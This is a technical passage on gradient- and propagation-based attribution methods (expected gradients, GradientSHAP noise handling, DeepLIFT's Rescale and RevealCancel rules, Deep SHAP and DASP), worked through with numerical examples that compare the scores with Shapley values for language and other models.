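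SmoothGrad therefore does little to correct for saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 only where the noisy input falls below 1. With σ = 0.5, this happens in 2.3 percent of draws, so the SmoothGrad value is 0.023, although raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1.

According to SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*, expected gradients combines IG, SHAP and SmoothGrad into one expectation. This describes the software when its noise setting, `local_smoothing`, is above 0. The default is 0, and the formula from Erion and colleagues has no noise term.

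A walkthrough of the source code by the blogger e0hyl, in *SHAP源码之GradientExplainer*, shows where the noise enters in SHAP's TensorFlow version. For each draw, the code replaces x with a noisy copy x + δ. It uses this copy both to compute the point on the line and to compute the difference that multiplies the gradient:

(x + δ − x′) · ∇f(x′ + α(x + δ − x′)).

Captum does the same in two stages. A general-purpose noise routine makes noisy copies of the input and draws a reference for each, and a second routine then treats each copy as the real input. The noise routine's standard deviation defaults to 1, but GradientShap changes that default to 0. Captum's description of GradientShap as adding white noise to each input is misleading, because it adds none by default.

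Interpreto differs from both. Its documentation describes the noise as added to the reference, with a default standard deviation of 0.1.

| Tool | Default noise | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0 | Input |
| Captum | 0 | Input |
| Interpreto | 0.1 | Reference, according to its documentation |

So two papers that both report "GradientSHAP" scores may have computed different things, even with the same model and references.

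### What noise does to completeness

For any one noisy copy and any one reference, the scores are ordinary IG scores and add up to f(x + δ) − f(x′). Averaging over both gives

sum of scores = E[f(x + δ)] − E[f(x′)].

The scores therefore explain the average output around x instead of the output at x. The two differ by E[f(x + δ)] − f(x), which for small noise and a smooth function is about σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of f.

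For f(x) = x² with an input of 1, a reference of 0 and σ = 0.5, the score is 1.25 instead of 1. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with the same input, reference and noise, it is 0.80 instead of 1, because noise in one direction lowers the output and noise in the other direction can't raise it. More draws make the estimate of 1.25 or 0.80 more precise but don't bring it closer to 1. Captum's convergence delta doesn't detect this discrepancy, because it compares each draw with the output on the noisy copy.

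Both libraries multiply the gradient by the noisy difference. If they took the gradient at the noisy point but multiplied it by the clean difference x − x′, the scores would not generally add up to either the true output change or the smoothed change. For f(x) = x³ with the same numbers, the score would be 1.25, while the true change is 1 and the smoothed change is 1.75.

Noise also gives scores to features that are the same in the input and the reference. Let f = x₁ + x₂², with an input of (1, 0), a reference of (0, 0) and σ = 0.5. Feature x₂ scores 0 without noise but 0.25 with it. In a language model, special tokens, or earlier words that the analyst deliberately kept the same in the reference, can therefore receive part of the credit.

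Adding noise to the reference instead is simpler to interpret, because it is ordinary expected gradients with random points around x′ as the reference distribution. The scores then add up to f(x) − E[f(x′ + δ)], so the method still explains the actual output, f(x). These points may not be sensible references for text, since a noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

Interpreto's documentation describes the multiplier as the input embedding, without subtracting the reference. If the code follows that description, the scores add up to the change in output only when the reference is zero. For f(x) = x with an input of 3 and a reference of 2, the score would be 3, although the output changes by only 1. The library also averages the scores of a word's tokens by default, so a word with token scores of 2 and 1 gets 1.5 instead of 3. An analyst who wants completeness should choose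 the sum.

The right amount of noise depends on the scale of the inputs. SHAP's image example uses a standard deviation of 0.5, with a note that this has to change for images on a different scale. Embeddings need more care because they have many coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a typical length of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If the coordinates of a token's embedding were typically about 0.02, the embedding would have a length of about 1.3, and the noise would be about five times as long. For language models, zero noise is the sensible default, and anyone who adds noise should report its standard deviation and the resulting change in f.

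### How the scores relate to Shapley values

Expected gradients averages IG (Aumann–Shapley) scores over the references in D, and the marginal Shapley value averages baseline Shapley values over the same references. The difference between the two is therefore the average difference between IG and the baseline Shapley value, which is zero only if the two scores agree for every reference or their disagreements cancel.

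For example, let f = x₁²·x₂ at the input (1, 1), and let each feature of the reference be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other:

| Reference | IG | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average | 0.417 and 0.333 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

Both averages add up to 0.75, but they divide it differently. More draws bring the estimate closer to 0.417 and 0.333, which are not the Shapley values.

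According to Captum's documentation, GradientShap approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. Both assumptions hold in this example, but the scores still differ from the Shapley values. Independence makes the conditional and marginal versions of the Shapley value equal, but it does not affect whether IG agrees with the Shapley value. Linearity of the explanation means only that the explanation is a sum of one score per feature, which is true of every method in this family. If the model itself were linear, the scores would be exact Shapley values, but then a single gradient would be enough. The claim would be justified if, for every reference, the output were linear in each token's presence variable separately.

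SHAP's documentation is more careful because it acknowledges that IG differs from SHAP values, but it presents sampling references as the change that makes IG approximate them. Sampling replaces the single reference with a distribution, as the marginal Shapley value requires, but keeps the straight-line path, which causes the disagreement in the table. Mei and Lin correctly write that Gradient SHAP is not generally identical to the exact Shapley value.

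Interpreto calls the method a Shapley value estimator with "strong consistency guarantees". In Lundberg and Lee's sense, consistency implies that a feature's score can't change if all its marginal contributions stay the same. The method doesn't guarantee this. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the functions x₁·x₂ and x₁²·x₂ have the same marginal contributions, but x₂ scores 1/2 for the first and 1/3 for the second. "Expected gradients" is the better name for the scores because it doesn't suggest that they are Shapley values.

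### The 2021 benchmark

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG, plain gradients and random scores on 18 metrics, using synthetic data with 60 features. The target was a linear function of the features, and features within some groups of three had correlations of 0.99. They trained the model on 900 examples and tested it on 100.

The metrics hide features in an order set by the attribution scores and measure how the output changes. One of them hides the features with the least positive scores first, replacing each with its average value. Better scores keep the output high for longer, which gives a larger area under the curve. On this metric expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random scores 0.03. Expected gradients came first on 17 of the 18 metrics, and IG scored slightly higher on the other. On a second dataset with independent features, expected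 gradients was first or tied for first on all 18.

The result was good evidence against using plain gradients as scores, but much weaker evidence for preferring expected gradients to IG. Most of the margins were only a few percent, and the significance test treated the 18 metrics as independent trials, although they shared the same data and model. Many of the metrics also replaced hidden features with averages or values from other examples, which is similar to how expected gradients defines a missing feature. The benchmark included no text, so evidence for using the method on language models has to come from later tests.

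### Drawing references for text

Both libraries require the references to have the same shape as the input, so for text, every reference needs the same number of tokens as the input. The references also have to be embeddings, because token IDs are arbitrary numbers. The point halfway between token 100 and token 300 is token 200, which may be an unrelated word. The analyst should look up the embeddings first and give the library a function that takes them as input.

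References can be made the same length as the prompt by cutting passages of exactly that length from a collection of texts. Shorter texts can also be padded, but this can make the scores depend on position. If most references are shorter than the prompt, words near its end are compared mostly with padding, while words near its start are compared with real words.

Every reference should keep the input's special tokens in the same places. Otherwise, the method would compare a marker that opens the user's turn with an ordinary word, and could give the marker a large share of the attribution simply because the model can't function normally without it. For a chat model, the simplest approach is to keep the whole template and replace only the user's message.

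Even then, the method matches words by position, so the seventh word of the prompt is compared with the seventh word of each reference, whatever their roles in the sentence. With a fixed reference, a word identical to the one in its position must score zero. Averaging over references means that no ordinary word has to score zero overall, but a common word such as "the" will sometimes be compared with itself and score zero in those draws.

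Real texts vary a lot, so estimating the scores can take many draws. Suppose a token's true score is 0.5 and its contribution has a standard deviation of 2 between draws (both numbers are invented). The standard error is 0.89 with 5 draws, which is larger than the score, 0.14 with 200 draws, and 0.05 with 1,600. To compare two tokens, the analyst should calculate the standard error from the difference between their contributions in each draw, because both scores use the same references and points, so their errors may be correlated.

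Deng and colleagues point out that averaging makes one odd reference less likely to dominate the result. The same strategy works for DeepLIFT and Shapley values. But the averaged scores account for the difference between the output and the average output over the references, so someone who wants to know why two particular prompts got different answers should use one prompt as the only reference for the other.

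Averaging can also hide disagreement between references. In a review, "fine" might score −1 against references with "excellent" in its place and 1 against references with "terrible", averaging zero. Random draws don't show this clearly, because each one uses only one point on the line between a reference and the input. Running IG with 50 steps for each of 10 carefully chosen references takes 500 passes and gives separate scores for each reference as well as their average. For explaining one important output, this is often better than using the 500 passes on random draws.

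## DeepLIFT: passing differences back through the network

Integrated Gradients and expected gradients take dozens or hundreds of passes through the model. DeepLIFT runs the model forward once on the input and once on the reference, then makes a single backward pass. It can do this because it compares every unit's activation in the two forward runs, not only the model's output. Starting from the output, it divides each unit's difference among the units that feed into it, until it reaches the tokens.

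### Contributions, multipliers and the chain rule

A unit's reference activation is its activation when the network runs on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues write Δt for the activation of unit t on the input minus its reference activation. Let x₁, …, xₙ be units, such as a whole layer, that are necessary and sufficient to compute t. DeepLIFT gives each one a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and the contributions must satisfy summation-to-delta:

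C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt.

When the xᵢ are the input features and t is the output, this is completeness.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx.

It resembles a derivative, but for a change of finite size. DeepLIFT has rules for the multipliers between neighbouring layers, and a chain rule combines them across the network. If inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, which feed z, then

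m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues derive this from a principle of inheritance. Input xᵢ accounts for the fraction C(xᵢ, yⱼ)/Δyⱼ of a hidden unit's difference, so it inherits that fraction of the unit's contribution to z:

C(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ C(xᵢ, yⱼ)/Δyⱼ · C(yⱼ, z).

Here C(yⱼ, z)/Δyⱼ is m(yⱼ, z) by definition. Dividing both sides by Δxᵢ turns C(xᵢ, yⱼ) into m(xᵢ, yⱼ), which gives the chain rule.

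The scores still add up after this step. Multiplying the chain rule by Δxᵢ and summing over the inputs gives

Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) · Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) · Δyⱼ = Δz.

The second equality uses summation-to-delta for each hidden unit, and the third uses it for z. Repeating the argument layer by layer proves completeness for the whole network. But inheritance is an assumption, since other ways of passing credit back would also satisfy completeness. DeepLIFT's chain rule is therefore a convention, unlike the chain rule for derivatives, which is a theorem about the function.

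### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The constant b is the same for the actual input and the reference, so it cancels and Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. Each xᵢ contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is wᵢ.

The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. If y = f(x), then x must receive all of Δy, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, this ratio is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

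These two rules can handle saturation. Take y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), with a reference of zero. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = ½, although its gradient is 0. The minus sign before the ReLU cancels the one before each input, so each input scores ½.

### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale applies one multiplier to everything that enters a nonlinearity, which can hide inputs that cancel each other. RevealCancel, which Shrikumar and colleagues added in 2017, separates Δx into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. In the simplest case these are the sums of the positive and negative terms wᵢΔxᵢ that enter the unit. With x⁰ as the reference activation, the two parts contribute

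Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)],

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)].

Each line averages the effect of adding one part first and of adding it second, so Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a two-player game. They add up to Δy, and the multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

### The minimum, layer by layer

A network can compute min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). The forward passes on the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3) give these activations:

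| Unit | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h = i₁ − i₂ | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| r = ReLU(h) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o = i₁ − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the Rescale rule, the backward pass goes as follows:

1. From o, the Linear rule gives a multiplier of 1 to i₁ and −1 to r.
2. From r, the Rescale rule gives h a multiplier of 0/−2 = 0.
3. From h, the Linear rule gives 1 to i₁ and −1 to i₂.
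4. Input i₁ reaches o by two routes, so its multiplier is 1 + (−1)(0)(1) = 1. For i₂ it is (−1)(0)(−1) = 0.
5. Multiplying by the differences, 1 and 3, gives scores of 1 and 0.

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. But i₂ does matter, because it keeps the ReLU's output at 0. If i₂ were 0, the ReLU would output 1 and the result would be 0.

RevealCancel changes only the second step. The positive part of Δh is 1, from i₁, and the negative part is −3, from i₂. The formulas give

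Δr⁺ = ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−3)] = ½,

Δr⁻ = ½[ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(1)] = −½.

The multipliers are therefore ½ for the positive part and −½/−3 = 1/6 for the negative part. Input i₁ gets a score of (1 − ½) × 1 = ½, and i₂ gets (−1)(1/6)(−1) × 3 = ½.

A program can easily get this wrong by giving every unit with zero difference a multiplier of zero. The difference of r is 0, but it consists of ½ and −½, and a zero multiplier would discard both parts and return 1 and 0 again. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore let units with zero difference keep their weight, divided equally between the positive and negative parts of the next unit.

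### Thresholds and noise

For the unit ReLU(x − 10), the gradient times input score jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes the threshold. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's multiplier at x = 10.01 is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, so the score is 0.01, which equals the change in output. The score grows smoothly from zero as x rises past the threshold. DeepLIFT assigns no score to the constant −10.

Rescale is sometimes the better rule for the same unit. Suppose x is the sum of two pieces of evidence, 12 and −5. The total of 7 is below the threshold of 10, so the output stays at 0 and Rescale scores both pieces 0. RevealCancel scores them 1 and −1, because 12 alone would have raised the output to 2. The zeros are more useful if the unit detects a pattern and totals below 10 are noise, but they hide the effect of the −5 if it is a real reason why the unit stayed off, as i₂ was in the minimum. The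 choice therefore depends on what the unit does, which is rarely known for the units of a language model.

### Explaining the logit

A bounded output makes scores from different inputs hard to compare, as the sigmoid example in the first section showed. In DeepLIFT, this happens because the final sigmoid's Rescale multiplier scales every score for an input by the same factor, which shrinks as the output saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the logit. The inventors' software, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, does this by default for sigmoid and softmax outputs.

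Logit scores still need the correction described in the first section, which subtracts a feature's average contribution to all n classes:

C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ).

Applying this formula directly to a language model would take one backward pass for every token in the vocabulary. The shortcut in the 2016 preprint is to centre each unit's weights in the last layer by subtracting their mean. If a unit has weights of 5, 3 and 1 to three logits, they become 2, 0 and −2. This subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the probabilities don't change, and a single backward pass gives the normalised scores.

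### How DeepLIFT differs from Integrated Gradients

For a single unit y = f(z), where z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, Rescale and Integrated Gradients give identical scores. Along the straight line from reference to input, z changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of f is Δy/Δz, which is the Rescale multiplier. Deng and colleagues therefore call the method layerwise Integrated Gradients, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the same result.

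DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions when a network has several layers. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the path and then averages the products. Ancona and colleagues show how to implement DeepLIFT's Rescale rule by replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity with its average slope and running ordinary backpropagation.

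They also compared the methods on image classifiers and on small models that classify film reviews. They removed random groups of features and checked how well the sum of each group's scores predicted the change in output. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results, except on a recurrent network that multiplies activations together.

Plain backpropagation multiplies the change in each factor of a product by the full value of the other factor, so the scores may not add up to the change in output. For example, with a reference of zero, the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) rises from 0 to 4 at (3, 2), but each input scores 4, for a total of 8. The 2016 preprint's rule for products instead uses the average of the other factor's actual and reference values as the multiplier, which gives scores of 2 and 2. Attention also multiplies activations, so DeepLIFT needs a rule of this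 kind for transformers.

### How it differs from layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method that also passes scores back one layer at a time. In its basic form, it has no reference and starts from the output itself. It divides each unit's score in proportion to wᵢxᵢ/(Σ wₖxₖ + b), so the constant b gets a share. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain that this keeps LRP's scores from adding up exactly to the output, while DeepLIFT removes b by taking differences. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 2 at x = 12. LRP gives x a score of 12 and the constant −10, whereas DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2.

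Ancona and colleagues prove that basic LRP equals gradient times input if every nonlinearity is a ReLU. It equals Rescale with a zero reference if the network has no additive biases and every nonlinearity maps 0 to 0. LRP can break down with a sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5. LRP's multiplier for a nonlinearity is the output divided by the input. For a sigmoid with an input of 0.01, this is about 50, while the Rescale multiplier is about 0.25. In their tests, LRP's scores on sigmoid networks were concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful.

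### Two networks for one function

To show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks in their appendix:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The outputs are always equal. If x₁ is at least 1, the quantities inside the outer ReLUs are the same, and if x₁ is less than 1, both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, the rules give these scores for x₁ and x₂:

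| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½, which halves the effects of both x₁ and x₂. In g, the threshold is in the first layer and applies only to x₁. The first ReLU reduces the effect of x₁ from 3 to 2, and the outer one has a multiplier of 1.

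Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT's attributions depend on implementation because the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences. The inequality they print is wrong. With one unit per layer, (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg) always equals Δf/Δg, because Δh cancels. Their conclusion still stands, because the dependence on implementation appears when several inputs meet at one unit, as in their example.

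RevealCancel passes this test but isn't invariant in general. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at (3, −2, −2) with a reference of zero, it gives scores of 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75 if all three inputs enter the ReLU directly. If a separate linear unit first adds x₁ and x₂, the scores become 1.5, −1 and −0.5. The function is the same, but x₂ and x₃ now get different scores even though they have the same role and value.

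In everyday use, rewriting a model's code can change its explanations without changing any of its outputs. For example, Captum's current code applies a special rule to the built-in minimum function and attributes ½ to each input at (1, 3). If a programmer writes the same function as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale and attributes 1 to i₁ and 0 to i₂.

### Speed and cancelling inputs

According to kundajelab, DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients, especially with many references, and its RevealCancel rule handles cases where Integrated Gradients may mislead. With 100 references and 50 steps for each, Integrated Gradients takes 5,000 backward passes and DeepLIFT takes 100. Expected gradients avoids most of the extra passes by sampling, which introduces random error.

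Inputs that cancel each other are a better argument for RevealCancel. In the earlier example of two tokens with weights of 5 and −5, whose total the model cubes, Integrated Gradients gave both tokens a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them 125 and −125, as the Shapley value did. Rescale also gives both 0, because the total stays at 0, where the derivative of the cube is 0.

But according to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* supports only Rescale, and kundajelab reports that two other widely used implementations also lack RevealCancel. Most users therefore get DeepLIFT's speed without RevealCancel's sensitivity to cancelling inputs. These implementations can still be useful for screening many predictions of one model whose code stays the same, but they are poorly suited to comparing two models, because the scores could differ even if the models computed the same function.

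### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested the three rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For each image, they looked for the pixels that made the network choose the true digit over another one, such as 8 over 3. They erased up to 157 of these pixels, a fifth of the image, and measured how far the log-odds moved toward the other digit. Over 1,000 images, erasing the pixels picked by RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than erasing those picked by Integrated Gradients, gradient times input or the other backpropagation methods. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

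The second test used simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. The researchers inserted up to three copies of the short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. They then trained a network to detect GATA1's pattern, TAL1's pattern, and the presence of both. The reference was the average frequency of each letter.

Detecting both patterns is like computing the minimum, because neither pattern is enough alone. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale, which fail on the minimum, also sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in every layer added noise, so the best combination kept Rescale in the convolutional layers, which act as pattern detectors.

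In the DNA test, the researchers could check the scores against patterns they had inserted themselves. But the best rules differed between the two tasks, and the researchers found them by trying several versions. Someone with a new kind of model can't choose the rules that way without a known answer to check against. The method has lasted longest in genomics, where tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* teaches a version that averages Rescale scores over several reference sequences.

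## How closely DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values

RevealCancel computes a two-player Shapley value at each unit, but Shrikumar and colleagues also claim that DeepLIFT as a whole is "a fast approximation" of the Shapley values if including an input means setting it to its actual value instead of its reference value. Under that definition, these are the baseline Shapley values for the same reference.

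For a linear model, DeepLIFT gives the exact Shapley values. Feature i adds wᵢΔxᵢ to the output regardless of the order in which features are added, so its average contribution is also wᵢΔxᵢ, which is what the Linear rule gives. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, prove this for DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and deleting one feature at a time, all with a reference of zero. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients stay exact on linear models with any other reference, but gradient times input does not, because its reference is always zero.

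In a nonlinear model, DeepLIFT can give a feature more or less attribution than its Shapley value. Both methods satisfy completeness, so their attributions have the same total. The errors therefore sum to zero across features, and a completeness check can't detect them.

### Errors within a single unit

For a unit y = f(z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe Rescale as handling the weighted sum and the nonlinearity f separately. Rescale gives z all of Δy, which is exactly its Shapley value because f has no other input. It then divides this amount among the inputs in proportion to wᵢΔxᵢ, as if the whole unit were linear.

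For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with a reference of zero, the sum rises from 0 to 6 and the output from 0 to 216. The multiplier is 36, so Rescale gives scores of 180 and 36. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. The difference comes from two terms in the expanded cube:

x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³ = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1.

The Shapley value splits the 75 and the 15 equally, which gives x₁ a total of 125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170. Rescale, which equals Integrated Gradients within a single unit, splits them in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 125 + 50 + 5 = 180.

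RevealCancel also gives 180 and 36. It separates positive inputs from negative ones, and here both are positive, so they form one group that receives all 216 and shares it in proportion to 5 and 1. RevealCancel is exact for a unit with one positive and one negative input. With more inputs it is usually an approximation, as in the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at (3, −2, −2):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
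|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Rescale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Input x₁ raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first, by 1 if it comes between the other two inputs, and by 0 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.33. RevealCancel adds the two negative inputs as a group, which leaves out the middle case, so it gives x₁ the average of 3 and 0, which is 1.5. Rescale gives every input 0 because the ReLU outputs 0 on both the reference and the input.

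In 2019, Chen and colleagues also tested a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, whose name suggests that it separates the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. On the cube, this would put the 5 and the 1 in different groups and give the exact values, 170 and 46. They compared the rules on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), using 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000 and a reference of zero. The variant came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. However, this comparison covers only a single unit, not a network of many units.

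### Errors from combining layers

Even if every unit splits its output among its inputs by exact Shapley values, the resulting scores can still differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. For example, in (x₁ · x₂) · x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of zero, the outer multiplication gives half the credit to x₃ and half to the product x₁ · x₂. The inner multiplication splits that half equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. The Shapley values are ⅓ each, because the three inputs are interchangeable.

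The output becomes 1 only when the last input arrives, so each input's share is the fraction of orders in which it comes last. The layered calculation counts only the four orders in which x₁ and x₂ are adjacent, leaving out "x₁, x₃, x₂" and "x₂, x₃, x₁". The result is the Owen value with x₁ and x₂ as a group, which would be sensible if they belonged together. In a network, however, the grouping depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Moving the brackets to x₁ · (x₂ · x₃) gives ½, ¼ and ¼, while a single three-way multiplication gives the correct ⅓ each.

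Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. DeepLIFT runs the network on only two inputs, so it has only two values for each hidden unit. The Shapley value also depends on the hidden unit's values when only some of the features are present. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the sum is 5 with x₁ alone and 1 with x₂ alone. DeepLIFT never evaluates the cube at either value, so it can't correctly divide the output between x₁ and x₂.

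The error can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function. In the earlier pair of ReLU networks, Rescale gave attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first and 2 and −1 for the second. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both, so Rescale matched them only for the first network.

### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee turned the connection with Shapley values into a method called Deep SHAP. It keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but takes the multipliers from Shapley values:

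1. Compute the Shapley values of each component's inputs, such as the inputs to one activation function.
2. Divide each value by the difference between that input and its reference value to get a multiplier.
3. Combine the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule.
4. Multiply the result for each feature by the feature's difference from its reference.

For a weighted sum or a function of one input, this gives the Linear and Rescale rules again. It differs mainly for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs. In the earlier example of three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0, the gradient would give all 5 to the first man, instead of the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm sorts the inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each added input. Deep SHAP still uses the chain rule, so it makes the same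 errors as DeepLIFT when it combines layers.

The 2017 version used the average input as its only reference. Chen and colleagues replaced this in 2019 with many references, running the method once for each and averaging the scores. They justify this with a theorem: the average of the Shapley values for single references equals the Shapley value for the whole distribution. The proof rearranges two sums. With W(S) as the weight of subset S in the Shapley formula,

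Σ_S W(S) · E[f(x_{S∪i}; X′_rest) − f(x_S; X′_rest)] = E[Σ_S W(S) · (f(x_{S∪i}; X′_rest) − f(x_S; X′_rest))].

The weights don't depend on the reference X′, so averaging over the references first or last gives the same result. On the right, the sum inside the average is the baseline Shapley value for one reference.

The theorem has narrower consequences than its wording suggests. Chen and colleagues begin with the conditional version of the Shapley value, but in the next line they replace it with one that ignores how features depend on each other. What they prove is therefore the result for the marginal version. The theorem also assumes exact Shapley values for each reference, whereas Deep SHAP averages approximations. For the cube at (5, 1) with two references, the Linear and Rescale rules give these scores:

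| Reference | Deep SHAP | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| (1, 0) | 172 and 43 | 166 and 49 |
| Average | 176 and 39.5 | 168 and 47.5 |

The average error is 8. Sampling more references from the same distribution would make the estimate of 176 less variable but would not move it toward 168. In other models, errors for different references could have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the method doesn't ensure this.

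A steady estimate can be useful even if it is biased. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a model that fed features extracted by a neural network into a collection of decision trees. They hid all 60 inputs, restored them in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the predictions recovered. Deep SHAP did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and another sampling method with 4,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that random noise worsened the sampling methods' results. However, the test measured how useful the rankings were, not how close the scores came to the Shapley values.

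### Measured errors on small networks

Ancona and colleagues measured that distance directly in 2019. They compared several methods with exact or heavily sampled Shapley values on three tasks, using a reference of zero:

| Task | Inputs | Source of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 measurements | Exact, with 262,144 model runs for each of 100 examples |
| Detecting patterns in DNA | 200 letters | About 800,000 rounds of sampling for each of 50 sequences |
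| Recognising digits | 784 pixels | Sampling on 50 images, with about 6 million model runs |

The researchers compared each method's attributions with the Shapley values using root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the errors, and rank correlation. On all three tasks, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were further from the Shapley values than the researchers' own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). On the DNA task, the most accurate backpropagation method was DeepLIFT with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. Shrikumar and colleagues had chosen the same combination because it found the inserted patterns with less noise.

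DASP avoids DeepLIFT's layering problem by working forward through the network instead of passing credit back. For each feature and each coalition size k, it considers a random set of k other features and approximates the sum entering each first-layer unit by a normal distribution. It then passes the mean and variance through the network, once with the feature and once without it. The difference between the two expected outputs estimates the feature's average contribution at that size, and averaging over sizes gives its score. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that DASP is also biased, because it treats the inputs to each hidden unit as independent, which is false when they come from the same earlier units.

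DASP would be hard to use on a language model. With 1,000 tokens and 10 coalition sizes, it needs about 10,000 evaluations, each requiring roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one. It also needs formulas for the mean and variance after every kind of layer, and Ancona and colleagues give them only for weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. Another method in the review, Shapley Explanation Networks, reduces the bias by requiring a special architecture in which each hidden unit has only about two to four inputs, so it can't explain an already trained language model. DeepLIFT has more bias than either method, but it works with more kinds of layers and needs far less computation than DASP.

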